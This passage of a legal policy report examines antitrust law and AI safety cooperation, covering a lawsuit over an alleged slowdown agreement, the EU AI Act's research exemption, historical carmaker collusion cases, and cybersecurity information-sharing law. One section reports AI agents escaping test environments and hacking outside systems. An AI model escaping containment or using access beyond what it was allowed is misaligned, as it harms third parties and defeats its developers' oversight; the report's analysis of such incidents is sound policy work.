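The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. The disputed word is therefore "agreement", and a judge could decide the case without defining safety.

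In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors demanding the same restrictions from each, and each could see that the others had received the letter. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could form an illegal conspiracy by knowingly joining the plan, even if they never met to agree on it. A public essay followed by public endorsements looks a little like that. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that a complaint must allege more than rivals behaving alike, and the AI companies could say that each simply endorsed a good idea. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators would be easy to defend, since one company can copy another's safety practice without any agreement. The weeks of private work that Lehane mentioned are harder to explain until somebody learns what the companies discussed.

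The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and neither side appears to have won a ruling by early December 2026.

The plaintiffs are not suing over research, so a better definition of safety research would probably not have prevented this lawsuit. The suit shows that companies can be sued even when their safety motive is sincere, and that plaintiffs will use companies' public statements about the law against them, including an honest statement that they need permission.

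The wording would matter more if Congress or an agency granted the waiver in Amodei's terms, because "certain kinds of safety conversations" barely defines what would be allowed. If two companies discuss how many weeks it takes to test a model for dangerous hacking skills, they are talking about safety, but each also learns roughly when the other can release its next model. The essay is similarly ambiguous about pacing, which Amodei explains as taking adequate time to make models safe and elsewhere as improving their capabilities more slowly. He adds that a coordinated strategy would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He thinks this makes a slowdown practical, but a plaintiff would quote it as proof that the companies wanted to stop competing on speed.

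The Schiff–Banks bill would make this argument harder to make because it lists risks and requires notice of delays. Amodei's first concern could qualify as autonomous improvement, but his proposal for general limits on the rate of progress would be harder to fit under the bill.

People also disagree about how broad the request is. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 later reported a request for a broad exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. A list of the conversations the companies want to have might help win over skeptics.

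*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gives government a larger role. The second step now has "democratic governments and industry" working together to govern the pace of AI, whereas in September the companies were to coordinate. Amodei also now proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and stresses that Anthropic has taken its own first steps voluntarily and unilaterally. If a law set the speed limit, the companies would not have to agree on one. The revised proposal fits Section 1 much better than the original.

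### Test agents that escaped and the EU research exemption

The agent escapes that alarmed Amodei have also led to a dispute in Europe over the word "research". OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Amodei describes Anthropic's incidents as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. In late September, according to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI said that its agents had escaped from a secure environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time.

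By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority.

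The act deals with research in several places, and they do not all point the same way.

| Provision | Wording | Effect on an escape from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Excludes systems and models made and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Little help to a company that plans to sell the model |
| Article 2(8), first part | Excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service | The companies' best argument |
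| Article 2(8), last part | Takes "testing in real world conditions" back out of the exclusion | The Commission's best reply, if an escape counts as such testing |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose model | Helps the companies if the model was unreleased |
| Article 55 | Requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from "development" | Helps the Commission, at least for models already on the market |

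The companies argue that they were testing models before release in closed environments, which Article 2(8) excludes, and that the escape was an accident. The act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation to collect reliable data, and the companies say nobody intended the agents to attack strangers' servers. On this reading, the act covers a planned trial in one hospital but not an unplanned attack on a company's computers.

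The Commission could answer that the conditions became real once the agents reached other people's computers. The developer's plans matter little to the owner of a hacked server. Protecting a developer because its containment failed would also reward poor containment, which is hard to reconcile with a law about safety. Even if the research is excluded, Article 2(8) requires it to comply with other EU law, though enforcement may then fall to other authorities, with different penalties.

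Much may depend on whether the model in the test was already on the market. Companies often test new versions of models that they already sell, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a developer's later work on a model, before and after release, as part of the same model's life cycle. The Commission could say that the exclusion had already ended if the agents ran on an updated version of a released model. The companies would have a stronger case if the agents ran on an entirely new model, at least until they released it.

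One more sentence could have prevented much of this dispute by ending the exclusion whenever a system acts on outside computers without their owners' permission, whether or not the developer meant it to. It would still be unclear when two versions are the same model. California's SB 53 avoids the larger problem because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well as its release.

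The Schiff–Banks bill has a gap similar to the European one. It protects joint "testing" of a covered risk without requiring the test to be contained. The gap would matter less in this bill, because an antitrust exemption doesn't limit the right of a hacked server's owner to sue for the damage. But the companies and the government could still disagree about whether cooperation after an escape was part of the test.

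### The carmakers' research on pollution

The best-known American case about joint research for the public good is the Justice Department's 1969 suit over the carmakers' pollution-control program. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors started the program in 1953 and agreed in 1955 to share the patents without royalties. According to the department, they had also agreed to install new devices only on the same date.

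In 1964 the carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers that June, the carmakers found they could have their own ready for the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled in October 1969 under a consent decree, a court order that the parties agree on. The decree ended their patent agreement, forbade them to agree to delay pollution controls, and made them license existing patents to others without royalties. Several cities and states objected because a settlement gave them no finding of guilt to use in their own lawsuits, but the Supreme Court let it stand in 1970. As a result, no judge decided which parts of the joint work were legitimate research and which were conspiracy.

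The dispute was over the phrase "cooperative program", which the companies used for the whole arrangement. The department objected to the common installation date and to the loss of any reason for a company to get ahead of the others. A narrower definition of research would not have helped, because the research was real and plainly about pollution. The NCRPA's exclusions, which Congress wrote 15 years later, would have separated the research from the common date fairly well.

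The decree did need its own definition, because it also barred the carmakers from exchanging confidential information about applied research on pollution controls, as distinct from basic research. That distinction may have worked for engine parts, where years could pass between a chemical finding and a device on a car. It would be much harder to apply to frontier developers, who can use a finding in their next training run. In 1981 the Reagan administration moved to loosen the decree as part of a package of help for the car industry.

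Farmers sued over crop damage from the smog, but in 1973 a federal appeals court held that they could not recover damages under antitrust law because their losses were not the kind of harm to competition that the law addresses. The people who suffer most from an agreement to hold back a safety technology may therefore be unable to sue over it, even though subscribers who get a slightly worse chatbot have a plausible claim.

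A more recent European case shows that a regulator may accept some parts of a technical collaboration and punish others. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The three had held regular technical meetings, and the Commission accepted some of that cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck of the AdBlue tank. But the companies had also agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and assured each other that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required.

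The legal term in the carmakers' case was "technical development", which the EU treaty expressly forbids agreements to limit. That term could matter to a slowdown agreement in Europe, where, as Constantin observes, companies have nobody to ask for a waiver, but it would be little obstacle to sharing safety tests. Under the existing wording, the carmakers could have lawfully cooperated on the filler neck if they had kept their plans for cleaner exhaust to themselves.

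### Court decisions on the joint-research act

Many hundreds of ventures have filed under the NCRPA, but courts have very rarely interpreted its definitions. There appears to be no reported decision on whether a project fell within the scope described in a research venture's notice. Two cases come closest to the questions here.

*Addamax v. Open Software Foundation* (1998) concerned a venture formed by computer makers, including IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard, to develop an operating system. Addamax, which sold security software, lost the competition to supply the venture and sued, alleging that the members had used their joint buying power to force prices down. A federal appeals court ruled against Addamax because any violation had not been a material cause of its business failure. The court also thought that a real venture making a new product should normally be judged under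 the rule of reason. It based that view on ordinary antitrust principles, so the outcome did not depend on the limits of the statutory definition.

*NSS Labs v. CrowdStrike*, filed in 2018, raised the question of what counts as a standards development organization under the NCRPA. NSS Labs, which tested security software and published the results, accused several software makers of using an industry group, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, to boycott testers who did not follow the group's rules. The group replied that it was a standards development organization and so was entitled to be judged under the rule of reason. The Justice Department told the court in 2019 that the group's status depended on facts, including whether it really balanced the interests of everyone affected, and that the protection did not extend to its member companies. The judge declined to decide the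 group's status at that early stage, and the case ended with the question unresolved.

The dispute was therefore over the term "standards development organization" and the underlying requirement to balance interests. A more precise rule, such as a limit on software makers' share of the votes, could have helped. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same challenge if three developers controlled it and an independent tester felt shut out. But the argument would be about who had a vote, and a judge could decide it without considering whether the standard was really about safety.

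The NCRPA may have led to few disputes over the word "research" mainly because so little depends on it. A plaintiff usually gains little by proving that a venture falls outside the act, and many companies settle before a court rules on the question. The small number of cases therefore does not show that the act's definitions are clear.

An antitrust exemption would be different, because a company that met the definition would win the case. The American tax credit for research suggests what happens when a definition of research is worth a lot of money. A company can claim the credit only if "substantially all" of its research activities are part of a process of experimentation, and Treasury regulations set the threshold at 80%. Companies and the tax authorities have still argued in court over the test for decades.

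In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a shipbuilder claimed the research tax credit for designing new vessels, arguing that it met the threshold because most parts of the vessels were new. A federal appeals court denied the credit, although nobody doubted that the company had designed something new. The court held that the test counts research activities, not parts of a ship, and that the company had not kept records showing how much of its employees' work was experimentation.

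Two developers with a shared preference dataset could be in the same position under the Schiff–Banks bill. Congress could prevent part of that dispute by choosing a unit, such as hours, and requiring companies to record their work in it from the start. As the shipbuilder's case shows, the companies would still have to prove which hours qualified as safety research.

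## Whether unclear or narrow definitions deter useful safety work

The evidence that vague or narrow definitions deter useful safety work is mostly testimony, because a project that companies are afraid to attempt never leads to a lawsuit. This testimony is good evidence that antitrust fears have held back joint work against distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. It is much weaker evidence that they have held back joint safety research in general, because rivalry could equally explain why companies do so little of it.

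### The Forum director's testimony

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified under oath to a House cybersecurity subcommittee in June 2026. He said American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and that distillation had probably contributed. He said the information needed to counter distillation was spread across many companies, but the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law to even have a conversation" about identifying it, and had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

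This is the best direct evidence of deterrence. Meserole runs the body through which the six members share information, and he named a specific subject they had avoided. He also raised antitrust without Fong asking about it. But Fong then moved on without asking what the members' lawyers had advised or what the companies would have done with permission.

Meserole's written statement for the same hearing, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), is milder. He asks for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and adds in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". He does not mention that the members had avoided the subject. An antitrust exemption would also leave export controls unchanged.

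Rivalry is a less convincing explanation for developers not working together on distillation than on most other subjects. Every leading developer loses business when a cheap copy of an American model comes out, so they all have a commercial reason to cooperate against copying. But they would have to compare information about suspicious accounts, and companies don't like showing customer records to a rival.

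Identifying distillation and countering it also raise different legal problems. When developers compare signs of copying, they exchange technical information, which is probably lawful, so unclear law could plausibly explain their hesitation. Countering distillation could mean agreeing to cut off the same customers, which a plaintiff could call a boycott. A lawyer who advises against that may be responding to a real legal risk rather than to unclear law. Clearer wording would help developers exchange information, but they might need an exemption to jointly refuse customers.

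### Predictions and requests from interested parties

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees", as quoted in Just Security. This was at least partly wrong, since in 2025 the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. But these were formal arrangements that lawyers could review in advance, and the institute was also worried about ordinary researchers talking to each other. It is harder to check whether lawyers have prevented those conversations, because there is no record of the ones that never took place.

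According to Felstead, Anthropic asked a US Commerce Department agency in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are allowed under antitrust law. That was two years before Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, so Anthropic did not invent the concern to support his call. But asking for guidance takes a company very little effort, and the request doesn't show that any project stopped for lack of it.

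Schnabel and Crane report in the same article that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns. This evidence bears more directly on the question, but readers can't tell who the employees were or which projects they had in mind. The employees may also blame lawyers because it is a polite way to turn down a rival.

Most of these witnesses have a stake in the answer. The companies fund the Forum and would gain legal protection, and Schnabel and Crane advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill. Meserole told the subcommittee that he was not advocating particular policies, but his organization's members would still benefit.

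An expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel who opposed special exceptions still accepted that fear of lawsuits may deter some useful projects. This view carries more weight coming from an opponent of exceptions, but it is an experienced lawyer's general impression, and the expert did not name an AI project that had failed for this reason.

### Cooperation that went ahead anyway

Developers have done a good deal together without an exemption. They exchange jailbreaks and pay for research through the Forum, and Anthropic included Google, a direct competitor, in Project Glasswing. The Forum still published its framework for rating jailbreaks in November 2026, two months after subscribers filed an antitrust suit against three of its members over the alleged slowdown agreement.

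These examples show that company lawyers will approve joint safety work when someone has written down its scope, but they don't rule out that other useful work was deterred. The companies have mostly shared information about flaws, tests, and access to models they had already released or were giving to partners. They have been much more reluctant to let rivals examine unreleased models or to share training methods. Both antitrust risk and the value of the trade secrets are higher in those cases, so either could explain the reluctance.

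A few facts suggest that rivalry limits cooperation. SpaceXAI is subject to the same antitrust law as the Forum's six members but has not joined them. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over its terms of service, not antitrust. Schnabel and Crane concede that competitive pressure and "personal rivalries" may also limit cooperation, though they consider antitrust fears a central factor.

The Forum also does not appear to have filed under the NCRPA to limit its members' damages. The members may have had good reasons, such as keeping their work out of the Federal Register. But a group worried mainly about triple damages would probably have seriously considered filing. If Miller is right that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, they are either misjudging the law or holding back for other reasons.

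Nobody appears to have measured how much each obstacle matters.

### The record of the 2015 cybersecurity exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Before Congress passed it, general counsels in many industries warned against sharing information about cyber threats. According to Lawfare, fear of antitrust and other liability inhibited sharing even where the actual risk was small. If that fear had been the main obstacle, companies should have shared much more after the act gave them an exemption, and continued to do so.

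Official reviews mostly count what was shared through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal portal that opened in 2016. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column is the combined number of threat indicators, such as details of an attack method, and defensive measures.

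| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The growth up to 2020 fits the idea that the exemption helped, although a new free service might have grown anyway. The later swings had other causes. Sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 while the exemption stayed in force. The inspectors found that one federal agency, which had contributed about 9 million items, had stopped taking part. According to The Record, they also blamed the fall in participants partly on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep them. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private company, which supplied 89% of the items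 in the portal's public collection.

The number of items is also a poor measure of their value. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found only limited progress in the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while participation was rising.

These figures are an imperfect test of an antitrust exemption because they cover only one federal portal. Antitrust law concerns what competitors share with each other, which they can do outside the portal. Legal permission was not enough to keep organizations sharing through the portal, but there are no portal figures from before the exemption, so the data can't be used to measure how much fear of antitrust law had held organizations back before 2015.

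The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by several inspectors general, is more revealing on that point. It covers 2023 and 2024, when the exemption was about eight years old but some companies still believed that sharing could raise "potential antitrust issues". The review doesn't give the number of companies or their reasons. They may not have known about the exemption or may have doubted that it covered what they wanted to share.

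The same review lists obstacles that no antitrust exemption could remove. Some companies feared that cooperating with law enforcement would hurt their business. Others were tired of receiving large numbers of poorly described indicators. AI developers could also grow tired of reports if they sent each other every minor jailbreak.

No court appears to have applied the act's antitrust exemption in a reported decision. The exemption may be working, as supporters could argue, or plaintiffs may never have had much of a case, since exchanging a list of hostile network addresses doesn't raise anyone's prices. Either way, a lawyer advising on distillation has no ruling on the exemption to consult.

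Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the act's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should update them to deal with subjects such as distillation. Felstead takes a similar view of research sharing between AI developers.

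An exemption that arguably covered some exchanges about distillation was therefore in force when Meserole testified. He did not say whether the Forum's members had considered relying on it. If they had, their caution would suggest that lawyers take little comfort from an exemption that only arguably applies, and that naming distillation in the Schiff–Banks bill could make a practical difference.

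### When the exemption lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it on November 12 until the end of January (McDonald Hopkins, *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). It lapsed again for a few days before a law signed on February 3, 2026 renewed it retroactively through September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap measure then extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

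Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants to add a free speech provision. The lapses therefore had little to do with how much companies were sharing. In that respect they are a better test than the act's passage, which came after companies had complained about the law.

Lawyers reacted quickly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to examine their sharing relationships immediately, and Morrison Foerster warned in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* that sharing had become riskier, particularly between private companies.

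Behavior seems to have changed less. Daniel said in autumn 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting or expanding. This is one person's impression, but he is well placed to see what companies share. If the same is true in AI, legal uncertainty would do less harm to the Forum's members, who already have an agreement, than to startups and other developers that have not begun sharing.

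Industry groups are more worried. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that a coalition of 35 of them asked Congress in November 2026 to extend the act's protections. Like the AI companies, these groups want protection for their own members.

Even a sharp fall in sharing would not have shown that antitrust law was the cause. The act's protections against other lawsuits and against disclosure in court expired at the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The federal cybersecurity agency was also issuing fewer alerts, which Daniel attributed to cuts in staff and funding. The main lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the act.

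### When lawyers treat a list as a limit

A narrow exemption could also discourage the work it leaves out. Most of that work would probably still be lawful, but a company lawyer with a list of six approved risks may tell researchers to stay within it. Two developers could then drop a joint study of why models invent court cases, which the Schiff–Banks bill doesn't cover, even though the bill would not make the study any riskier.

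There is no direct evidence that the 2015 act deterred useful safety work, although the Forum's hesitation over distillation is consistent with such an effect. A statute can reduce this risk by stating that work outside its definition is not presumed illegal.

### How to tell legal fear from commercial reluctance

Better evidence is possible, because the two explanations predict different behavior.

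| Where to look | If legal fear is the main obstacle | If commercial reluctance is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that a company rejected | Managers approved them, and antitrust lawyers objected | Managers refused before asking the lawyers |
| New official guidance on one subject | Sharing on that subject grows, while sharing on others stays about the same | Sharing hardly changes |
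| Safety methods that are harmless to publish | The company publishes them on its own | The company keeps them secret |

Company records would be the most direct evidence of whether unclear or narrow definitions deter safety work. If the developers in the instruction-following project abandoned it, their emails would probably show whether a lawyer stopped it or a manager did not want a rival to see the training method. Companies rarely release legal advice, but an independent reviewer could interview researchers and lawyers in confidence and publish only aggregate results.

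Publication is a useful test of whether antitrust law deters developers from sharing safety work, because publishing requires no agreement with a rival. A Google executive said at the June hearing that the company already publishes a quarterly report on how attackers misuse AI. A developer that neither shares nor publishes a safer training method can hardly blame antitrust law. The test doesn't work for jailbreaks or ways of detecting distillation, since attackers would also read what was published.

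The guidance test would be the easiest to arrange. The Justice Department and the FTC could issue a statement on distillation, and the Forum could publish how many exchanges its members had on each subject without revealing what they shared. The counts would have to begin before the statement came out to show whether it made a difference.
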